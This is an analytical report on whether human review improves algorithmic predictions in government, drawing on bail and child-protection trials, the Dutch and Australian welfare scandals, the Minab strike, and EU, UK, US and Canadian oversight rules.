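Observational studies rely on assumptions about how judges differ. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided many of these assumptions by running a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the first of its kind in a court. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants based on age and criminal history. A separate formula, based on how much risk the county will tolerate, converts the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the scores and recommendation only in a randomly selected set of cases.

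Randomisation gets round selective labels in a neat way. Imagine 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released, and offended | 140 | 130 |
| Released, and did not offend | 560 | 590 |
| Not released | 300 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many of the 300 and the 280 detained defendants would have behaved well. But random assignment made the two groups alike, so about the same number of defendants in each group, H, would behave well if released. The judge without the tool wrongly held H − 560 people and wrongly released 140, for a total of H − 420 errors. The judge with the tool made (H − 590) + 130, or H − 460, errors. H cancels out when we subtract one total from the other, so the tool prevented 40 errors.

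*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial from Imai's team, found that the algorithm had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and found no detectable change in the share of wrong decisions.

The tool's recommendation influenced the judge somewhat. Decisions matched it in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 75% when the judge had. But the judge imposed cash bail in roughly 25% of cases whether or not the recommendation was shown. When the two disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

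Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. This is harder, because the tool would have released some people whom the judge held, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results compatible with the data. They still found that the tool alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about failure to appear and new violent crime. A language model they tried also did worse than the judge, though models have improved a great deal since 2024.

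Human discretion looks harmful in one set of bail studies and useful in another, partly because the algorithms differ. The New York researchers trained a complex model on local data, while Dane County used a nine-factor formula. The threshold also matters. The first Dane County analysis suggested that the tool's recommendations were too severe unless the county gave heavy weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes. A judge who ignored them may have predicted no better than the tool but been less willing to demand money from people who would probably have returned to court anyway.

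The trial covered one county and used interim data, so it provides little evidence about other courts, but its results fit the wider record. A 2019 review of 22 observational studies, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found weak evidence that imprisonment and reoffending fell slightly after risk tools were adopted. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges paid less attention to a sentencing tool over time. Automation bias would produce the opposite pattern, so officials blindly following the tools does not seem to be the main problem, at least in American courts.

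### When the score was wrong

Child protection agencies in the United States receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving the staff who screen these reports a score from 1 to 20 for each family. The score is based on public records and estimates the chance that a child will be in foster care within two years. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor approves a worker's request to close the case.

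For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault as a natural test of human review. They recalculated what the scores should have been and compared the workers' decisions with both sets of scores.

The workers used the tool, as their decisions moved closer to its scores after the agency introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence against the idea that officials stop using their own judgment when they are given a score.

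It is also a favourable case for human review, because the fault lay in facts about the family, such as its history with the agency, and a worker could read much of that history on another screen. A score can also be wrong when the software has every fact right but the family turns out to be unusual. The study did not test whether workers catch that kind of error, because it used the correctly calculated score as its standard. It also did not measure what happened to the children.

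In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions in the same county. If workers had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families they investigated would have been 20 percentage points. Their actual decisions reduced it to 9. The workers told the researchers they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm could not take into account. The smaller gap does not prove that their decisions were more accurate, since nobody knows what the right gap would have been.

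### A trial that counted injuries

Selective labels also affect child protection. The Allegheny score predicts foster care placement, which the agency itself decides on, so the agency can make its own predictions come true.

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills used a better measure in a randomised trial that they first reported in 2022. Teams of social workers in another US county met to decide which reports to investigate, and they could see an algorithm's score for a random selection of the reports. The researchers counted how many of the children later went to hospital with injuries. Hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency has investigated, so the researchers could follow every child.

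Access to the score reduced these hospital visits by about 30%. Serious injuries are uncommon, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger. But this is still some of the strongest evidence that a prediction can help officials protect people.

The teams did more than follow the scores to get this result. Their meeting notes suggest that the score covered the family's history, which freed them to concentrate on the details of the new allegation. The algorithm did not use those details, so the teams were adding information, whereas the Allegheny workers had caught errors in the software's calculations. Both contributions depend on officials having a different source of information from the software, so a tool that could also read the allegation might leave the teams with less to add.

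### Accurate forecasts that nobody used

Officials can also exercise control by ignoring a good forecaster. US intelligence agencies did this in the 2010s, though the forecasts came from crowds of people, not AI.

In 2010 US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and the price served as the forecast. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, and the results were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. The agencies also paid for a forecasting tournament, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's Good Judgment Project won. The project trained forecasters, put them in teams and gave more weight to the best, and its forecasts were more accurate than the market's.

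Almost none of the platforms' forecasts reached decision-makers. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz 2022) reports that finished intelligence analyses cited the platforms about twice a year. One official estimated that the prediction market had appeared in 10 to 20 reports in total. No office would take permanent responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council ran it at first but handed it back to the research agency that had built it, which did not consider running a mature system part of its job. Its funding ran out in 2020.

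Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who knew the programmes, from regional analysts to a national security adviser, and sorted their explanations, which could fall under more than one heading:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Little interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Hard to use, or hard to understand | 8% |

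The interviewees hardly mentioned opacity as an obstacle, even though a market price comes with no explanation and intelligence analysts are supposed to explain their reasoning. Analysts seem to have been more concerned about their standing, because a crowd forecast gives a senior expert no more say than a junior one, and a record of numerical predictions can embarrass whoever made them. The researchers found most of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so sceptics may be missing, but enthusiasts would have had little reason to invent these obstacles.

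Officials' lack of interest in probabilities may be partly reasonable. A minister who hears that the chance of a nuclear test is 60% still wants to know why, what would change it and what the government could do. Language models can at least write answers to these questions, whereas a prediction market produces only a price, so officials may find AI forecasts easier to use than crowd forecasts. But ease of use would not give any office a reason to take charge of the forecasts.

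An analyst's failure to open a forecast is hard to notice afterwards because it leaves no disagreement to study. When a judge overrides an algorithm, by contrast, the court can compare the recommendation with the decision. The agencies knew how accurate the crowd's forecasts had been, because the outcomes of its questions became known, but they could not tell which decisions the forecasts would have improved.

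### When discretion added information

People improved on a prediction most clearly when they had relevant information that the system lacked. Allegheny's staff could read the family's record, and the teams in the randomised trial discussed the allegation. The few successful bail judges seem to have considered how serious the alleged offence was.

Discretion increased error when officials gave weight to vivid but uninformative details. The New York judges did this with the current charge, and the weaker bail judges did it with an out-of-state address. These judges could all have given sensible-sounding reasons for their decisions, so requiring them to explain overrides would have caught few bad overrides.

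The quality of the system matters just as much. A reviewer must be far more selective about overriding an accurate system than a poor one to satisfy the override condition. Dane County's tool was crude and its recommendations were harsh, so a judge could depart from it often without doing harm. The hurricane forecasters are probably more skilled at their task than most judges are at predicting whether defendants will flee, and they get feedback every few days. They still lost accuracy on storm tracks by departing from a better model.

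Nearly all of the court and child protection studies tested simple formulas or modest statistical models that were at best somewhat better than the officials, so they are limited evidence about the AI of late 2026. Hurricane forecasting is the only one of these cases in which experts worked for a whole season beside an AI that clearly outperformed them. The forecasters kept their authority and gave up some accuracy, and they could measure how much. A court with an equally superior algorithm would face the same choice but could not measure the accuracy it gave up.

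Quick feedback is therefore valuable even when it does not make people better than the machine. The Hurricane Center can see that it should rely more on DeepMind's model for tracks than for strength. Most of the bail judges whose overrides were no better than random had no way to learn this, because the people they wrongly detained had no chance to show that detention was unnecessary.

The agencies in these studies are also unlikely to be typical. A county that lets researchers randomise its decisions, or gives them the records of a software fault, is probably more careful than most. Courts and public inquiries, rather than field studies, exposed the worst failures, such as the welfare scandals.

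## Inquiries and court cases where human control failed

Researchers can usually study an agency only if it cooperates. A court or a public inquiry can make officials testify and hand over memos, so its findings are often the best evidence of how an organisation lost control. The Dutch parliament and an Australian royal commission used these powers to investigate their countries' welfare scandals. By contrast, the American military is investigating its own strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

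### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax service pays parents childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model, trained on past cases, to score each application on the chance that something was wrong with it. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they had no information about why the model had given a family a high score. They could read the file but could not tell whether the score had a reasonable basis.

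One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax service €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

A high score led only to a check. The all-or-nothing rule that the service then applied ruined families. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove they had paid the last €500 of their own share of the costs could have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019, and later admitted that it had done so for too long. An official could therefore review a flagged case carefully, apply the rule correctly and still bankrupt the family. A more accurate model would have found more parents with faulty paperwork and exposed them to the same rule.

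Suspicion came from people as well as from the model. In the case that brought the affair to light, a team of fraud investigators had stopped the benefits of a few hundred families because they used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised this in 2017. That year, one of the service's legal advisers wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but managers did not follow the advice.

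A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It concluded that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax service and ministers. The government resigned the following month.

### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped a different Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), without finding that any of its predictions were wrong. SyRI let public bodies combine records on work, benefits, taxes, debts, housing and much else, and flag people in chosen neighbourhoods as worth investigating for fraud. On paper it had two layers of human review, since a ministry unit examined the flags before passing them on and the agencies that received them then made their own inquiries.

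The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them, so the judges could not establish how the system worked or whether the state had described it correctly. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them, so few could have challenged a flag. The court also saw a risk of discrimination because the authorities had used SyRI only in poorer districts.

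The court held that the law behind SyRI had too few safeguards and violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. The state did not appeal. Accuracy would probably not have changed the ruling, because the judges objected that neither they nor the people SyRI flagged could check the system. Danaher similarly argues that citizens must be able to understand the procedures that coerce them.

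### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used rule-based income averaging, not predictive AI. It is relevant here because officials failed to stop it even though any of them could have reproduced its results with a calculator.

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office holds income figures for the whole year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the two automatically. If a person did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year.

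Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads that income over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She reported her income honestly, but the system calculates that she was overpaid and sends her a debt notice.

Compliance officers used to investigate such discrepancies before raising a debt, often by asking employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the automated scheme started about that many each week. The department made this possible by removing the officers from most cases and leaving people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

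Officials bypassed the scheme's other checks. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal sent to the cabinet omitted this advice. Tribunal members later ruled against individual debts, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court set a precedent and the scheme continued. In early 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department with evidence that the scheme was raising false debts. It continued to do so until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

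Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman when he investigated.

Opacity was therefore not the problem, although an opaque system would have given the same officials another excuse. Making a system understandable helps only if someone who understands it wants to stop it and has the power to do so.

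### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential military targets. It supported almost all the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Senior US officials said the Pentagon used it to pick out priority targets and help choose weapons, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven is only partly predictive AI. Some of its models estimate what an object in an image is, but much of the system gathers and displays information people already have.

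On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. Satellite images show that the building once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrances and a painted sports field. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the base, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

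The evidence that American missiles hit the school is therefore strong, although the government has not formally accepted responsibility. Explanations of why it happened are less certain, because they come from officials who spoke anonymously:

- **Old data.** Officers at US Central Command, which runs the war, reportedly set the coordinates using a Defense Intelligence Agency entry that still labelled the building as military.
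- **Ignored alerts.** The Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays reporting by CNN. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".
- **Reliance on AI.** In September officials involved in the Pentagon's review described a series of preventable failures, one of which was overreliance on AI, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

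The claim about AI is the weakest. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and that it looked like a common human error. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). GZERO Media points out that people now blame AI for military mistakes even without evidence that anyone used it.

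The accounts could all be true if planners trusted an old record more readily because it reached them through a modern system. But if commanders dismissed the platform's alerts, their error was overriding the software when it was right, not automation bias.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and that Central Command kept it. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered staff to withhold it until after the 3 November elections. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

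### A thousand targets in a day

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure.

Planners can check targets before a war starts, so review doesn't have to keep pace with the strikes. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare one site with recent images. A thousand sites would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. The two agencies responsible for this kind of information have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with military commands, according to The New York Times. Even if a proper check took ten times as long, these analysts could have finished in a few weeks.

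The United States also chose when to attack, so it could have waited until analysts had checked the list, although delay might have lost it the element of surprise. The New Arab reported that analysts were unable to update all the information before the strikes began. If so, whoever set the date also decided, in effect, how many targets would go unchecked. Once missiles were being fired every 86 seconds, an officer approving a strike could do little except trust that somebody had checked the target earlier.

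AI makes this kind of bottleneck more likely because it speeds up the production of targets but not their verification. Robodebt did the same with debts. In both cases the organisation could have slowed to the pace of its reviewers, but it would have lost most of what it gained from automation.

### Why the checks failed

The overseers often had no power over what caused the harm. Dutch staff could clear a family of suspicion but could not soften the repayment rule, and Taylor could report false debts but not suspend the scheme. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticizes the lack of a rule requiring the Pentagon to pause and order an independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm. Sterz and colleagues would say that such overseers lack causal power, which more training would not have given them.

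Responsibility was also spread so widely that each body could assume another had done the checking. One Australian department ran Robodebt while another handled the policy and law behind it. At Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the target data, a second agency supplied satellite images and Central Command was supposed to verify the result. The companies involved may know even less. Anthropic's language model Claude worked alongside Maven, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part, if any, it had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Tracing responsibility requires one person who both understands the system and answers for it, and nobody has publicly identified such a person for the Minab strike.

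This problem is older than AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for an arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. Deferring to another organisation can therefore do as much harm as deferring to a machine, and is harder to notice because relying on a specialist agency is usually sensible.

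In each of the welfare scandals, somebody inside the organisation saw the problem years before it stopped, but their superiors had reasons not to listen. Robodebt was supposed to save the government a great deal of money, and the Dutch tax service was under political pressure to be tough on fraud. The American military may have discouraged bad news more directly. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always does a full review of the intelligence after a strike, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered one for Minab by early July. A year earlier, such a review had contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. An official defended the decision, telling Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review.

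Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether a decision was right. Without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. Cohen's sources also said Central Command had restricted access to the interviews about Minab, which could have helped officers still launching strikes to avoid the same mistake.

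### Failures without a total to compare them with

These cases cannot show how often human control fails, because they leave out the decisions in which it worked. An official who corrects a bad score does not cause an inquiry. Minab became known because so many children died, while a missile that hit an empty warehouse by mistake might never attract attention. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the number of strikes in which Maven's algorithms helped in earlier conflicts is classified. It found that civilian harm rose in Somalia after the military introduced Maven, but a change in the fighting or in the rules for strikes could also have caused the rise.

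Hindsight also makes the ignored warnings look more useful than they may have been. Investigators find the memo that turned out to be right and have little reason to look for false alarms. If most of the target entries for Iran carried an alert about old data, and most of those sites were still military, the alert on the school would not have stood out. Nobody has published the number of alerts, which would help show whether commanders were reckless or the warning system was useless.

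It is equally hard to tell whether better prediction would have helped. In one earlier case it may have made things worse. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Shabibi reports, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside it. Barakat said the men were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim that they were civilians.

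A better system might have recognised the school at Minab from its playground. One of The New Arab's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that its findings never reached the target database.

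## What laws on human oversight require

People reviewed the flags in the Dutch childcare affair and approved the strikes on Iran, but they did not prevent the harm. Legislators have nevertheless responded to predictive AI mainly by requiring a person who can review and overrule its output. Under the main laws, this person should have authority and training, but there is far less in them about how the person could tell a good output from a bad one, and hardly anything about what to do when the system is more accurate than the person.

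Legal texts are good evidence of what governments demand, but poor evidence of what happens in offices. The five rules below cover most of the range:

| Rule | What the person must do | What it covers | Status in December 2026 | Must the person be able to judge each output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | "High-risk" systems | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Partly |
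| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Take a real part in the decision, or step in afterwards | Significant decisions about individuals | Applies; amendment pending in July 2026 | Not stated |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Be meaningfully involved, or step in afterwards | Significant decisions about individuals | In force since February 2026 | Left to guidance |
| US budget office memo, 2025 | Oversee, with suitable training | "High-impact" federal AI | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply | Assumed to follow from training |
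| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Make the final decision | Federal decisions with a high impact on people | In force | Assumed |

Most of these rules concern decisions about individuals, so they usually impose no requirements on an official who relies on an AI's forecast of a war or an election.

### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its main duties on high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and that police use to assess someone's risk of offending. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

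- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

An overseer can do much of this without being able to judge individual predictions. Kozlovski distinguishes knowing a system's inner logic from knowing how it typically behaves. An official who knows that a risk score is well calibrated for most claimants but unreliable for the self-employed has the second kind of knowledge, and in the ordinary sense understands the system's capacities and limitations. Noticing malfunctions is harder. An overseer can tell that something is wrong when every claimant gets the same score, but a score of 60 that should have been 40 looks normal.

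Article 14 also lets the overseer override the system but does not say when to do so, and an overseer who uses this power badly still complies. Awareness of automation bias is the least demanding item on the list, and perhaps the least useful. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals whom the researchers had warned about a discriminatory AI followed it about as often as others followed a fair one.

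The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Taylor, the compliance officer who reported Robodebt's false debts, had the competence but not the authority. To meet this requirement, an agency would have to give someone like her that authority.

The laws do not require anyone to show that oversight improves decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that no clear standard defines when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough, and that compliance tests will be complicated to develop. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but will find it much harder to check whether staff press the button at the right times.

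The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be far too short for a reoffending score, because people may take years to reoffend. An agency that deleted its logs that soon could not compare its officials' overrides with what happened later.

Article 14 requires people to verify an output only when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The rule is sensible here because people can check a match by comparing two photographs, but they have no equivalent way to check a prediction that a claimant will be overpaid next year. National or EU law may waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

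### A delay of sixteen months or more

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes benefits and policing. On 24 July, nine days before the deadline, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act to move the date to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess compliance.

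Public authorities can have even longer to comply for systems already in use when the rules start. Such systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring even unchanged ones into line by 2 August 2030. If one agency starts using a benefits score in November 2027 and another starts using the same score in January 2028, the second must comply at once, while the first could have until August 2030. An agency that doubts its oversight is adequate therefore has a reason to start using a system before the rules begin.

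The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and an agency could probably comply by offering a course.

### The ban on some crime prediction

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban applies however accurate the system is. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it rests on the principle that the authorities should judge people on what they have done rather than on what a system predicts they will do.

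The ban is narrow, however. It does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences. It also exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Most tools that predict reoffending use a criminal record, so they probably fall outside the ban and count as high-risk instead. The European Commission's guidelines say that any additional facts must be real, substantial and meaningful, so that agencies cannot avoid the ban by adding a token one.

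The exemption makes sense if the person leads and the AI helps. But an official who knows that the AI predicts better than they do has good reason to let it lead while still writing up the case as a human assessment, and the file would look the same either way.

A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action to enforce it or the Act's other bans. Older laws and ordinary scrutiny have had more effect in at least one case. Staff at the Dutch probation service used OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that the tool relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The Dutch justice ministry then told the service to fix it or stop using it.

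### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards.

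Read literally, the word "solely" lets an agency avoid the article by having someone sign off at the end. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation of the score, because the bank could not explain it and SCHUFA would have had no duty to.

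Under the ruling, a more accurate score is more likely to count as the decision, because officials have more reason to rely on it. An agency could therefore fall under Article 22 because its staff reasonably trust a system that outperforms them.

In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. In the SyRI case, the Dutch state had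 refused to show the judges its risk model.

An opaque system can meet this standard. Engineers can change a claimant's recorded income, run the model again and report that the score would have been 35 instead of 60, even if nobody understands how the model works. The claimant could then spot that the recorded income was wrong. But neither the claimant nor an official could tell from the explanation whether 60 was a good prediction given the correct facts. The explanation can also mislead when several inputs matter together, because changing one at a time may make each look unimportant.

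Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that member states dropped the change from their early compromise text, which suggests they had doubts too. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted on 1 July that the package still had to go through the EU's legislative process, so the original wording remained in force.

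### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can further define what counts as meaningful through regulations.

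The test therefore makes explicit what the EU court had to read into the word "solely". But failing it now matters less, because a British agency may fully automate a decision that doesn't rely on sensitive data, such as health records, provided that it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

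In 2020, under the earlier law, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set out what meaningful review involves. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the system, and they should weigh its recommendation alongside all the other information about the case. Rubber-stamping does not count as meaningful review. The office also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have really assessed its outputs, the decisions may count as solely automated.

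Frequent agreement with a mediocre system is a reasonable warning sign of careless review, but it is nearly useless as a sign when the system is very good. If a system is right in 97% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 97% of the time, while a reviewer who approved everything without checking would agree 100% of the time. Over 200 cases, that is a difference of only six overrides. To tell the two reviewers apart, a regulator has to look at the overrides and check whether they were correct.

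### The American memo and the Canadian directive

US federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memo. M-25-21 covers high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Because it includes safety, it reaches further than most of the other rules and could cover an evacuation forecast as well as a benefits score.

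Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and give those affected a way to appeal. They must also ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. An agency that cannot meet these requirements is supposed to stop using the system, though its chief AI officer can waive them. A further memo in December 2025 added rules on buying language models, but those rules concern political neutrality more than oversight.

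The memo does more than Article 14 to ensure that the agency knows how well the system performs, because it requires testing and monitoring regardless of what the reviewer does. It is also easier to undo, because an administration can withdraw a memo without Congress's approval, as the current administration did with the previous memo.

Canada's directive covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. An agency answers a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels of potential impact. On the two lower levels, the system may decide by itself. On the two higher levels, the 2021 wording that Green quotes requires specific points for human intervention in the process, and "the final decision must be made by a human". Canada revised the directive in 2025 but kept the graded approach.

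Canada's directive requires a person to be involved in a decision when the stakes are high enough, regardless of whether the person or the system is more accurate. This is fine if people improve on the system's accuracy, but if they reduce it, the requirement leads to more mistakes in the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

### Security and defence

The strongest duties mostly don't apply when governments use prediction in secret. A clause of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The American memo also excludes national security systems. Maven would therefore fall outside both, as would most AI forecasts of an invasion that a foreign minister might see.

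The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A supplier that sells the same system to an intelligence service and to the police has to comply with the Act. Applying this limit requires distinguishing national security from ordinary public security, which is hard in practice, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. A system that predicts who might commit a terrorist attack could plausibly fall under either.

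The campaign group Privacy International argues in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) that British intelligence agencies are using AI with few guardrails. The agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. Privacy International also finds serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act, the main surveillance law, and wants clear prohibitions on some uses of AI, especially automated decisions.

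The group's legal analysis is better supported than its account of what the agencies do. The group thinks the agencies can probably use AI to track and predict people's movements and to identify targets, but it inferred this from procurement notices, leaks, public speeches and what other countries do. The agencies may have strict internal rules that outsiders cannot see. Secrecy makes these questions impossible to settle. It also prevents the people affected from contesting a prediction, because they will rarely learn that it exists.

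### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, a researcher then at the University of Michigan, examined how policies like these describe the human's job. He looked for recent legislation, searched academic and news articles, and collected manuals and court rulings on American criminal justice scores and the Allegheny child protection tool. This produced 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about the American tools. He then read each for its central principle and found three approaches:

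| Approach | Documents |
|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 |
| Insist that people keep their discretion | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 |

Even the seven most demanding documents did not define "meaningful" precisely. They suggested that reviewers should understand the system, be able to override it and not depend on it.

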